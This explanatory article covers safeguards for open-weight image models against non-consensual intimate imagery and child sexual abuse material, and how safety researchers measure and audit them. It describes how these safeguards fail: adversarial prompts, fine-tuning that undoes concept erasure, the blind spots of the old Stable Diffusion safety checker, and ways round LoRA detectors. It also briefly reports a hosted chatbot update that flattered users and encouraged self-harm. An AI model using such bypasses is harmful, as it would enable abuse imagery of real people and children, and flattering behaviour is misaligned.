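# Inference-Time Filters, Weight Edits and Data Filtering as Defences for Open-Weight Image Models

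## Open-weight image models and the three places to put a control

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Some developers offer a hosted model, which runs on their own servers and which users reach through a website or programming interface. Others release an open-weight model, publishing its weights (the trained parameters that determine what it draws) so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Stable Diffusion, released by Stability AI in August 2022, made open-weight photorealistic image generation widely available. Successors have followed steadily, including FLUX.2 from the German company Black Forest Labs in 2025 and Ideogram 4.0 in 2026.

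Most uses of these models are harmless. Research and policy debate focus mostly on two harmful uses, the creation of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). NCII means sexual images of real people made without their consent. In United States law, CSAM covers any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) defines the AI-generated kind to include both edited photographs and wholly synthetic pictures. The legal status of drawings and other fictional depictions varies between countries.

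NCII and CSAM dominate the evidence partly because people have used open-weight models to make them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM. The images also tend to have a victim even when they are synthetic. Ó Ciardha and colleagues list survivors of past abuse whose likeness reappears in new images, children whose classmates make explicit pictures of them, and people blackmailed with fabricated material. Few people dispute that developers should prevent both NCII and CSAM, whereas there is more disagreement about adult nudity or the imitation of an artist's style. Black Forest Labs (2026) singles out NCII and CSAM when it describes its own safeguards.

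Researchers cannot, for legal and ethical reasons, try to generate CSAM and count how often they succeed. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) instead used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Much of what researchers know about controls on image models comes from similar stand-ins.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

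Diffusion models are the dominant type of text-to-image model, as *Not All Layers Are Created Equal* (2026) notes. They learn to remove noise. During training, the developer adds a known amount of random noise to a captioned picture and adjusts the network to predict that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. The adjustments aim to minimise the squared difference between the predicted noise and the added noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise the network predicts, gradually producing a picture that fits the prompt.

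Most open-weight releases follow a design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues. It has three parts:

- The **text encoder** converts the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning.
- The **denoising network** does the repeated noise removal. At several depths it compares each region of the unfinished picture with the encoded words and draws information from the words that fit that region, a mechanism known as cross-attention.
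- The **image decoder** turns the result into pixels.

The decoder is necessary because the denoising happens on a compressed version of the picture. The decoder is one half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to shrink pictures and restore them. With eightfold compression along each side, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a 64 by 64 grid, and the denoising network handles only the grid. Earlier diffusion models mostly worked on full-size pixels and needed a lot of computing. Rombach and colleagues cite 150 to 1,000 days on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor, to train the strongest of them, and about five days on a newer A100 to produce 50,000 pictures. Their stated aim was to make such models accessible to people without those resources, and compression is a large part of why image models now run on home computers.

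Image models have grown since Stable Diffusion, but for the purpose of placing a control, their layout is the same: text encoder, denoising network, decoder. Stable Diffusion had about 860 million parameters in the denoising network and 123 million in the text encoder, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). FLUX.2 [dev], an open-weight model, has a 32-billion-parameter denoising network and uses a 24-billion-parameter model that handles both text and images to interpret the prompt (Black Forest Labs, *FLUX.2*, 2025). Developers have also moved from an older network design, the U-Net, to the transformer, the architecture behind large language models (*FreeFuse*, 2025). Many newer models use flow matching, which the University of Virginia's *image generation guide* (2026) describes as a cleaner variant of diffusion that needs fewer steps.

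One further piece of the process matters for later sections. Left to itself, the denoising network may follow a prompt only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a way to strengthen the prompt's influence. During training, the developer blanks out some of the captions, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, blanked out 20% of them. At each step of generation the program then computes both predictions and combines them:

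guided prediction = ε(∅) + s × [ε(c) − ε(∅)]

Here ε(c) is the predicted noise given the prompt c, ε(∅) is the prediction with an empty prompt, and s is the guidance scale, a number of 1 or more. The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes. Suppose that at some point in the picture the network predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. A scale of 1 gives 0.3, the ordinary prediction, and a scale of 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w) × ε(c) − w × ε(∅), where w is s − 1. A higher scale yields pictures that are individually better and match the prompt more closely, but are less varied. Adding a negative multiple of the difference pushes the picture away from what the prompt describes, and several controls in later sections build on that.

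### What is in a download

The page for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* on the hosting site Hugging Face lists what a user gets: a licence, a 64.4-gigabyte main weights file, and folders for the text encoder, the tokenizer (which cuts the prompt into pieces for the encoder), the transformer that does the denoising, the 336-megabyte autoencoder, and the scheduler, which sets how much noise to remove at each step. None of the listed components checks prompts or finished pictures. When a developer does supply such a check, as with the first Stable Diffusion release, it is separate from the model and a user can leave it out.

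Someone who has these files controls the whole generation process. They can change the starting noise, the number of steps and the guidance scale, replace the text encoder, rewrite the surrounding code, or alter the weights themselves. The user of a hosted model normally controls little more than the prompt, which the operator can see and refuse. Some operators give users more control by selling fine-tuning of their hosted models.

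Running a downloaded model does not take special equipment. Creţu and colleagues report that the first generation of Stable Diffusion generates an image in seconds on a graphics processor and in minutes on an ordinary one. Current models are far larger, but Black Forest Labs offers a reduced-precision version of FLUX.2 [dev] for consumer graphics cards. The Decoder's *Ideogram 4.0 drops as an open-weight model with native 2K resolution* reports that users can run Ideogram's model on their own hardware and fine-tune it on their own data.

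### Fine-tuning, LoRA and personalisation

Fine-tuning is further training of a released model on a smaller set of captioned images. It changes the model's weights somewhat but not its size, and makes the model better at producing the kind of image in the set. The training objective is usually still noise prediction. The fine-tuner needs far fewer images than the original developer did, because the model has already learned from an enormous collection.

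Personalisation takes this to an extreme. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed that three to five pictures of a particular dog, backpack or toy are enough to teach a model that subject. After training on the pictures, paired with a new label for the subject, the model can draw it in places and poses that none of them contained. Training on so few examples can make the model forget what other dogs look like, so Ruiz and colleagues mixed in pictures of ordinary dogs that the model itself had generated. Training took about five minutes on one A100.

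Personalisation needs new pictures only for a person's likeness, because the original model supplies the bodies, poses, lighting and settings. This is why it matters so much in the debate over NCII. Ordinary photographs of a person are enough, so the possible targets have widened from celebrities to almost anyone with a few pictures online, as Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Video Deepfake Abuse*. A developer also cannot prevent such images by keeping particular people out of the training data, because making the images depends on whether the model can generate sexual content at all.

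Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lets people fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources and share the results more easily. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced it for language models in *LoRA*. Most of a network's weights sit in large matrices, or tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each original matrix W₀ unchanged and learns a correction to it, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W₀. A matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 holds a million numbers, but if B has four columns and A has four rows, the correction takes only 8,000. Hu and colleagues cut the file for each adaptation of the language model GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

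LoRA training produces a small add-on file that does nothing without the original model. A user can load it when needed, swap it for another, or merge it permanently into the weights. *Diffu-LoRA* (Li and Zhu, 2026) describes a shared image model with a separate add-on for each subject. The files' small size makes them easy to share through public repositories. *FreeFuse* calls LoRA the most widely used method of customising open image models.

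Some recent models can reproduce a person's likeness without fine-tuning. FLUX.2 accepts up to ten reference pictures alongside the prompt and can carry a person or object from them into a new image. This makes any control that relies on the effort of fine-tuning a model to a particular face less effective.

### Where the controls go

In data filtering, the earliest of the three controls, the developer removes pictures of an unwanted concept from the training set before training, in the hope that the model never learns to draw it. According to Creţu and colleagues, the standard approach is to train only the denoising network from scratch and reuse an existing text encoder and autoencoder, so filtering affects only the denoising network, which maps text to images.

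In a weight edit, the developer changes the parameters of a trained model so that it stops producing certain content. Researchers call this concept erasure when the target is a single concept, such as nudity or one painter's style. An edit takes much less compute than retraining, and users who download the edited model get the edit too.

Inference-time filters work while the model is in use. One kind checks the prompt before generation starts, another intervenes in the denoising steps, and a third inspects the finished image and can block it. Filters don't change what the model is able to generate, but the operator of a hosted model can improve them at any time without changing the weights.

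These controls can work together, and Casper and colleagues treat data curation and tamper-resistant training as complementary defences. How much each control contributes depends on what people do to the model. Three kinds of stress recur throughout the evidence.

Releasing a model's weights is enough to remove some protections, even if nobody attacks the model. Casper and colleagues call external filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. The developer also loses the ability to monitor misuse, suspend accounts, or correct mistakes. They illustrate this with two OpenAI language models. In April 2025, an update to the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A developer can take down the download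 page or publish a safer successor, but existing copies will still work, and their owners can copy them again.

Conditions on the download do not change this much. Black Forest Labs requires people who download from its page to share contact details, accept a non-commercial licence and acknowledge a use policy. Unsloth's *FLUX.2 [dev]* is an unmodified copy of the weights, which the software company republished so that people could download them without these steps. The licence still applies to the copy, but Black Forest Labs no longer decides who gets it. Kamachee and colleagues consider usage terms for open-weight models effectively unenforceable. They also describe how modifiers adapt a model and upload the result for others to adapt, so a weakness in the original can persist in versions its developer has never seen. Openness makes recall impossible, but it also has benefits, including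 independent safety research that a hosted model would not permit.

An **adversarial prompt** is an input chosen to produce an image that a control is meant to prevent. It requires no change to the weights, so hosted and open-weight models are both exposed. The operator of a hosted model can notice a run of suspicious requests and block the account, but a person with a downloaded copy can try as many prompts as they like, unobserved.

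Fine-tuning can restore what an edit suppressed, or teach a model what data filtering kept from it. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that even benign fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour. They think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic goal is tamper resistance, which means making a safeguard withstand so much modification that removing it becomes onerous. Creţu and colleagues suggest aiming for a level of resistance at which adapting an open-weight model to a prohibited use takes about as much effort as training one from scratch. With existing methods, adapting a model typically takes less than an hour on a small graphics processor.

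## How to measure whether a control holds

No finite test can show that an image model will never produce a certain kind of image. There are too many prompts and starting noises to try, and nobody understands these models well enough to prove it mathematically. Creţu and colleagues therefore borrow an idea from cryptography and ask how much effort an attacker needs. They frame this as a game between the model's developer and an attacker who wants a particular kind of image.

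### The security game

The adversary chooses a way of adapting the model (T), a distribution of prompts (P) and a distribution of starting noise (Z). One round of the game has four steps:

1. The adversary adapts the model M, which gives M′ = T(M).
2. They draw a prompt p from P and a noise pattern z from Z.
3. The adapted model generates an image, x = M′(p, z).
4. A labelling function L assigns properties to the image. The adversary wins if these match the properties they wanted.

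Most users of hosted models only write prompts, so their T changes nothing, but someone who has downloaded the weights can choose T, P and Z freely. The wanted properties may cover only whether the prohibited concept is present, or they may also include photorealism, apparent age or, as with NCII, a particular person's likeness.

Let r be the probability of winning with one attempt. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − r, so n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − r)^n. The number of attempts needed to succeed with probability α, written Q, is the smallest n for which

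1 − (1 − r)^n ≥ α, or equivalently n ≥ ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − r).

Creţu and colleagues set α at 0.95. If r is 25%, ten attempts give a 94.4% chance of success and eleven give 95.8%, so Q is 11. If r is 1%, Q is 299. For small r, Q is roughly 3/r. The times below assume that the adversary needs five seconds to generate and check each image.

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance | Time at five seconds each |
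|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 55 seconds |
| 1% | 299 | 25 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4.2 hours |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 173 days |

A control that stops 99 attempts out of 100 therefore delays a patient user by less than half an hour. The total time an adversary needs is t₁ + t₂ × Q, where t₁ is the time to adapt the model and t₂ the time to generate and label one image. The developer decides how long this should be, and Creţu and colleagues mention 20 years as an example. At five seconds per image on a single machine, prompting alone would take that long only if r were below about one in 42 million, so they want t₁ to be very large for an open-weight model. For a hosted model they focus on Q, since its operator can limit the number of attempts.

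The formula assumes that the adversary learns nothing between attempts. In practice people keep the prompts that came close, so they may need fewer attempts than Q. A Q of a dozen is enough to show that a control fails, but Creţu and colleagues doubt that a large Q could establish safety against perpetrators who may share computing costs and be willing to wait for days.

### Attack success rates depend on the prompts

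Most studies report an attack success rate, which is r measured on a chosen set of prompts. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a version of it as the average of φ(M′(p)) over prompts p from some distribution, where φ is 1 if the image shows the concept and 0 if it does not. The result therefore depends on the model, the prompts and the method used to determine φ.

Other studies report the erasure proportion, the percentage by which a control reduces the number of prohibited images. This is easily confused with the success rate, the percentage of attempts that produce a prohibited image. If the original model has a success rate of 40%, a control with an erasure proportion of 90% reduces it to 4%. At that rate, 74 independent attempts give a 95% chance of producing at least one prohibited image.

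The share of unsafe pictures a model produces depends heavily on the prompts used to test it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) benchmarked 13 erasure methods in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They first ran the unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4 on four lists of prompts and had experts label the pictures for nudity, violence and horror. The share of unsafe pictures ranged from 23% on one list to 76% on another. The list with the most toxic prompts had the lowest share, so offensive wording did not explain the difference.

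A real adversary looks for the prompts that work best rather than keeping to a fixed list. The average success rate over a fixed list can't be higher than that of the best prompts, so a fixed-prompt test gives a lower bound on the attacker's success rate. Anyone who reads it as an estimate will think the model is safer than it is.

Chen and colleagues also used an automated search to find adversarial prompts. A negative prompt (an instruction that steers each denoising step away from the content it describes) reduced unsafe images by 72% on the ordinary lists and by 34% on the adversarial prompts, where it reduced nudity by only 6%. The reduction from SelfD, which learns an internal direction away from the unwanted concept, fell from 56% to 11%. Several methods did better on the adversarial prompts, including a weight edit called MACE, whose reduction rose from 34% to 85%. The two tests used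 different versions of some methods, so the comparison isn't clean. At the least, a method's rank on ordinary prompts is a poor guide to its rank on adversarial ones.

### Detectors make mistakes

For nudity, φ is usually NudeNet, a detector that marks exposed body parts in a picture and gives each a confidence score. Researchers choose which parts count and how confident the detector must be. These choices differ across the three studies below, so their success rates are not comparable. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) and *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) both set the threshold at 0.6, but *Erased but Recoverable* counts only buttocks, female breasts and female genitalia, while *Beyond Text Prompts* counts nine categories, including feet, armpits and bellies. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.8 because NudeNet raises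 many false alarms at lower settings.

The choice of which detection categories to count can reverse a result. *ScaleErasure* (2026) reports 1,042 NudeNet detections on an unmodified model's pictures, 680 of them armpits or bellies. After a weight edit called UCE, the total fell by 38%, to 646, but detections of exposed female breasts rose from 283 to 303 and of female genitalia from 2 to 13.

False alarms are common too. In one test in *VisualErase* (2026), NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 images, although a stricter check found recognisable explicit anatomy in none of them. On 83 images with known labels, the stricter check raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 explicit images.

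Such errors matter most when a control works well. Suppose a model produces a prohibited image once in 1,000 attempts, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless pictures. The measured rate will be about 5.1%, which implies that an adversary needs 58 attempts when the true number is 2,995. Missed images make the measured rate too low. Chen and colleagues compared four detectors with their experts' labels and chose a model that answers yes-or-no questions about a picture. One of the rejected detectors was right about horror 74% of the time but missed 84% of the horror images. Its accuracy was still 74% because most pictures in the set contained no horror.

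Human raters avoid some of these problems, but they did not always agree in the study by Creţu and colleagues. The study asked people how confident they were that a picture showed the target, on a scale from −3 to 3, and counted any positive answer as a success.

### The cost to harmless images

Researchers also check what a control does to ordinary pictures, because a model that produced only grey noise would have an attack success rate of zero. They usually measure quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. A lower FID is better. They measure fidelity to the prompt with the CLIP score, which uses a separate network trained on pictures and captions to rate how closely a picture matches its prompt.

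MACE illustrates why success rates should be reported alongside measures such as FID and CLIP score. Its resistance to adversarial prompts was among the best in the benchmark, but on 10,000 everyday captions it had an FID of 51.2 and a CLIP score of 16.4. ESD-u, a gentler weight edit, had an FID of 17.8 and a CLIP score of 24.7. Part of MACE's resistance may come from the edited model following prompts less well.

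An average score can also miss a decline in how well a model draws particular subjects. Creţu and colleagues found that an overall quality score barely changed after they filtered a training set, although one of the models trained on filtered data was worse at drawing playgrounds.

### Counting fine-tuning steps

Researchers commonly measure tamper resistance by the number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands. Each step updates the weights once, using a small batch of images. A high count can still mean little protection, because steps are fast. Creţu and colleagues ran 5,000 steps of eight images each in 16 minutes on a single graphics processor. A safeguard that withstood only those 5,000 steps would add about a quarter of an hour to t₁. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it unclear whether collecting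 the training data would be a bigger obstacle.

Step counts from different studies are hard to compare, because the effect of each step depends on the learning rate, the training method and the choice of images. A fuller test is to repeat the other measurements after fine-tuning. *Erased but Recoverable* does this for several weight edits. It reports FID, CLIP score, and success rates for plain and adversarial prompts, all before and after three kinds of fine-tuning.

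Results also depend on who runs the test. According to Casper and colleagues, whose evidence comes mainly from language models, researchers who propose a defence often report that it resists fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when outsiders attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold for only several hundred steps. Part of this gap may come from the units, since one step can use many examples. But there is good reason to expect a real gap too, because a defence can resist the attacks its designers anticipated and fail against others, and designers who choose the attack settings have little incentive to look for the most damaging ones.

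Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) independently re-evaluated ten leading erasure methods in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* and found that most fell short, especially in robustness and in preserving harmless content. Developers rarely publish such tests before releasing a model. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning results beforehand.

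### Stand-ins for illegal content

All of these measures require someone to generate, or try to generate, the prohibited images. For CSAM, that is a crime in the United States and several other jurisdictions, whatever the purpose, so researchers without special legal permission use proxy concepts, such as the child wearing glasses. Creţu and colleagues chose this proxy because, like CSAM, it combines a child with another concept that a model may have learned separately. Glasses, like nudity, can also change how recognisable the subject is as a child. To test whether fine-tuning can teach a model something entirely absent from its training data, they used a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model's training.

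Nobody can check how well a proxy matches the target. Pictures of children with glasses contain faces and clothed bodies, so they can't be used to test whether a model can draw particular poses or faceless images. Creţu and colleagues accept that CSAM is more complex than their proxy. If CSAM is also harder to generate, their attempt counts are too low for the real target. Comparing two models on the same proxy is safer than relying on absolute numbers, because some of the mismatch affects both models equally.

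### Auditing without generating images

In July 2026, researchers from MIT and the child-safety non-profit Thorn announced a way to test for harmful capability without producing any output (WebWire, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*). *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called Gaussian probing, and uses it to examine LoRA add-on files.

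The auditor loads an add-on into its base model and feeds in random noise with no prompt. As the denoising network runs, the auditor records its activations, the intermediate numbers inside chosen layers, and never passes the result to the image decoder. With m noise samples and K denoising steps, the add-on's fingerprint is

(1 / mK) × the sum of the activations over all samples and steps.

A simple classifier then learns to distinguish the fingerprints of harmless, adult and CSAM add-ons. This works because fine-tuning on one kind of content shifts the network's average response to noise in a characteristic direction.

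Suriyakumar and colleagues tested this on about 1,000 harmless and adult add-ons from a public platform, and on CSAM add-ons that remained with authorised organisations. The classifier caught all 18 CSAM files for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for SDXL and all 74 for FLUX.1-dev. It wrongly flagged under 1% of harmless files for the first two models and 4.21% for FLUX.1-dev. Some adult files also triggered it, though a few of those may have involved CSAM.

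The press release describes this as 100 percent accuracy, but the figure is a detection rate, which excludes false alarms. On a platform with 100,000 harmless FLUX.1-dev add-ons, a 4.21% error rate would mean 4,210 wrongly flagged files. The samples are also small. By the attempts formula, a classifier that misses 15% of CSAM files would still catch 18 out of 18 about one time in twenty. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against reading the results as near-perfect detection in deployment.

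In one attempt at disguise, rescaling an add-on's weights weakened an alternative classifier that read the weights directly, but did not weaken Gaussian probing. However, probing only detects whether someone trained a particular add-on directly on prohibited material. It does not cover merged models or combinations of add-ons, and Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether a similar method could work on a base model. A developer therefore can't yet use it to find out whether a new release is safe.

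*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, analyses a LoRA's weights without running the model. The method takes the correction matrix BA that the LoRA adds to a layer and computes its leading left singular vector, the direction in which the correction pushes the layer's output most strongly. In the simplest case, the correction is γwaᵀ, where a is the cue that activates it, w is what it adds to the output and γ is its strength. The singular vector then recovers w whatever the value of γ, so rescaling the LoRA does not hide w.

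Africa and colleagues trained 300 add-ons on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults. Their classifier scored 0.993 at separating the age groups, compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they hid the age behind a trigger word, the score fell to 0.83. They also found two moderately effective ways to evade the check, and withheld the details. An add-on that draws children is not evidence of abuse, and because all of their tests used harmless proxies, they did not test whether the method can recognise the combination of children and sexual content.

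## Filters on prompts and images

The simplest inference-time filter is a list of forbidden words. The program that runs the image model checks each prompt against the list and refuses any prompt that contains a listed word. A list takes little time to write and almost none to run, and anyone can see which word caused a refusal. Its mistakes are also easy to predict. A ban on "naked" blocks a request for a naked mole-rat but allows a prompt that describes nudity without using a listed word. Lists are especially poor at catching requests for CSAM, because "child" is too common a word to ban.

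### Prompt classifiers

A prompt classifier is a language model trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable prompts. It takes the whole prompt and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the service refuses. For example, *Qwen3-CSAM-Guard-0.6b-v1*, which an individual developer called urtho published on Hugging Face, flags requests for CSAM in several languages before they reach an image-generation service. Judging by its name, it has about 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion in the denoising network of FLUX.2 [dev], so running it adds little to the computation needed to generate an image.

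Large services can run much bigger models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes two checks on each request. First, a language model compares the request with OpenAI's policy and can block it before it reaches the image model. A second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about a user's intent, then checks the text together with any uploaded pictures. Checking both together matters for edits, because an ordinary photograph and a short instruction can form a request for NCII even when neither would trigger a filter alone.

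Operators that accept uploads can also use hash matching, which compares each picture with fingerprints of known abuse images. OpenAI's guide *Build with child safety in mind* points developers to fingerprint lists, including one for AI-generated material, from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US non-profit that receives companies' reports of CSAM. Hash matching can stop someone from uploading a known image for editing, but a newly generated picture has no fingerprint on file to match.

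Every prompt filter has to assess a request before the picture exists. The classifier and the image model's text encoder are usually different networks with different training, so they can process the same words differently. A prompt that gets a low score from the classifier may still produce a prohibited picture. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the most toxic prompts did not produce the most unsafe pictures, so wording alone is a weak guide to what a model will produce.

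### Steering during generation

Instead of refusing a request, a steering method changes the picture while the model is making it. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) introduced an early version after finding that Stable Diffusion produced a significant amount of inappropriate content. To the two noise predictions of classifier-free guidance, with the prompt and without it, the method adds a third, ε(S), for a text S that describes what the picture should not contain:

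guided prediction = ε(∅) + s × [ε(c) − ε(∅) − γ]

γ = μ × [ε(S) − ε(∅)]

The symbols ε(c), ε(∅) and s mean the same as in the ordinary formula. The new term γ points towards the unwanted content, so subtracting it pushes the picture away from that content. The weight μ sets the strength of the push. The program calculates μ separately for each point of the compressed picture by comparing ε(c) with ε(S), and sets it to zero where the comparison does not indicate that the prompt is leading towards the unwanted content.

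In the earlier example, the network predicted 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, and a guidance scale of 3 gave 0.5. Suppose the prediction for the unwanted content is 0.4 and μ is 0.25. Then γ is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and the guided prediction falls to 0.2 + 3 × (0.1 − 0.05) = 0.35. Where μ is zero, it stays at 0.5. Two refinements limit the damage to the rest of the picture. The correction begins only after the first few denoising steps, which set the overall composition. Part of the correction also carries over from each step to the next, so it builds up in directions that persist.

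A negative prompt is a cruder version of the same idea. It replaces the empty prompt in the ordinary guidance formula, so it pushes the whole picture away from the unwanted content at every step, whether or not that content was going to appear. Safe Latent Diffusion is meant to leave harmless pictures nearly unchanged, but it runs the denoising network three times per step instead of the two that ordinary guidance needs, which takes about 50% more computation.

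Both techniques rely on the network's own prediction for the unwanted text, so they can only push away from what the network associates with those words. This may partly explain why the negative prompt in Chen and colleagues' benchmark did much worse on adversarial prompts than on ordinary ones. Later methods intervene at other points. *SteerDiff* (2024), for example, moves the encoded prompt away from inappropriate concepts before it reaches the denoising network. In one test with adversarial prompts for nudity, 25.36% of attacks against SteerDiff succeeded, the lowest rate among the defences compared. At that rate, an adversary would still need only about 11 attempts for a 95% chance of success.

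A false alarm is less disruptive for ordinary users with steering than with a classifier, because they get a slightly different picture instead of none. But steering alone doesn't give the operator a classification to log or flag an account for review.

### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

The third kind of filter examines the finished picture. The first public release of Stable Diffusion came with one, known as the safety checker, whose design the developers did not document. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code what it did:

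1. Stable Diffusion generates a picture from the user's prompt.
2. The image encoder of CLIP, the network behind the CLIP score, converts the picture into an embedding e, a long list of numbers that represents its content.
3. The checker compares e with 17 stored embeddings, c₁ to c₁₇. Each came from a word or phrase for an unwanted concept, passed through CLIP's text encoder.
4. If the similarity to any stored embedding exceeds that concept's threshold, the user gets a black picture.

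The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

cos(e, cᵢ) = (e · cᵢ) / (|e| × |cᵢ|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It can be used to compare text with images because CLIP's training places a picture's embedding close to that of the text describing it, so the embedding of the word "nudity" should lie near the embeddings of nude pictures.

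The checker also had three "special care" embeddings. If a picture was close to any of these, the checker lowered its thresholds for all 17 concepts. Suppose a picture's similarity to a concept is 0.19, which would normally pass because the threshold is 0.20. If the picture were also close to a special care concept and the threshold dropped to 0.18, the checker would block it.

The developers had published the embeddings but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, and the three special care concepts all described children, so the checker was stricter about sexual content when a child seemed to be in the picture. It had no concept for violence or gore, so violent pictures passed, including pictures of violence against children. The checker also did not restrict realistic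 pictures of real people, so its only protection against NCII was its detection of nudity.

The filter was unreliable even for sexual content. It blocked many straightforward requests, but one indirectly worded prompt got explicit pictures past it about half the time. At that rate, five attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. Rando and colleagues thought that checking parts of a picture separately, or retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight, might help.

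The checker also raised false alarms. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 pictures. It blocked none when they replaced Trump's name with Joe Biden's, Penélope Cruz's, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP happened to place pictures of Trump near the sexual concepts. Nobody had intended this, and a developer could not have found it by reading the list of concepts.

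The team behind the model admitted that the checker was far from perfect and said they had hidden the words to spare users explicit language. Rando and colleagues argued that the secrecy did more harm than good, because developers who built products on Stable Diffusion could not see that they needed a separate filter for violence.

These results are for a filter from 2022. Newer filters can apply a written policy. In *FVH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of image generators, several models receive a finished picture and a policy covering ten areas of risk, from graphic violence to dangerous medical advice. The models also consider any readable text in the picture, and some return a short explanation with the verdict. An operator can extend such a filter by editing the policy, but would need to test how reliably the model applies the new wording.

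### Choosing a threshold

Any filter that produces a score needs a threshold, and with a higher threshold it flags fewer harmless images but misses more prohibited ones. Recall is the share of prohibited images that a filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged images that are prohibited. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are prohibited. At a low threshold, a filter might flag 95 of them along with 90 harmless images, for a recall of 95% and a precision of 51%. At a higher threshold, it might flag 70 prohibited images and only 5 harmless ones, which lowers recall to 70% and raises precision to 93%.

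The right threshold depends on what happens to a flagged picture. If the service only withholds it, a low threshold makes sense, because after a false alarm the user just has to try again. If a flag can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities, a false alarm may seriously harm an innocent person. An operator can therefore use two thresholds, blocking pictures that score above the lower one and sending only those above the higher one to human reviewers.

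Precision also depends on how common prohibited images are. A classifier that has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 1% of harmless images has a precision of about 99% on a test set with equal numbers of prohibited and harmless images. On a service where one image in 10,000 is prohibited, the same classifier would find 90 of the 100 prohibited images in a million and wrongly flag 9,999 harmless ones, so its precision would be below 1%.

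### OpenAI's CSAM classifier

Operators have had little public information to guide these choices for CSAM. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for CSAM that is not already in a fingerprint database. In November 2026 OpenAI released another, free to vetted organisations, and published a model card, which describes how it built and tested the system. This was the first model card for any CSAM classifier, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) by ROOST, a maker of free safety software that was a launch partner.

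The classifier scores how likely each image is to show child sexual abuse and separately signals whether an abuse image may be AI-generated. NCMEC helped OpenAI train and test it on access-controlled material from past cases. This allowed them to measure performance on real CSAM, whereas researchers studying image generators have to use harmless proxies. The model card (OpenAI, 2026) covers offline evaluation on a fixed set of images, online evaluation on a live service's traffic, and trials by outside partners.

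OpenAI estimated that, on images users uploaded to ChatGPT, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports. Flagged images were also about twice as likely to contain abuse, which follows from the first result. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images of which 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 with about the same 100, and precision would rise from 10% to 19%. Reviewers would have about half as many images to look at. This doesn't mean that the classifier catches more abuse, and neither figure gives the share that it misses.

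The partners measured different things. At fal, a company that runs image models for other businesses, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. The fal figure is a precision and the SafetyKit figure is a recall, measured on different material, so they can't be combined into an overall accuracy. A third partner, invideo AI, reported that one flagged case in four led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules as well as on the classifier.

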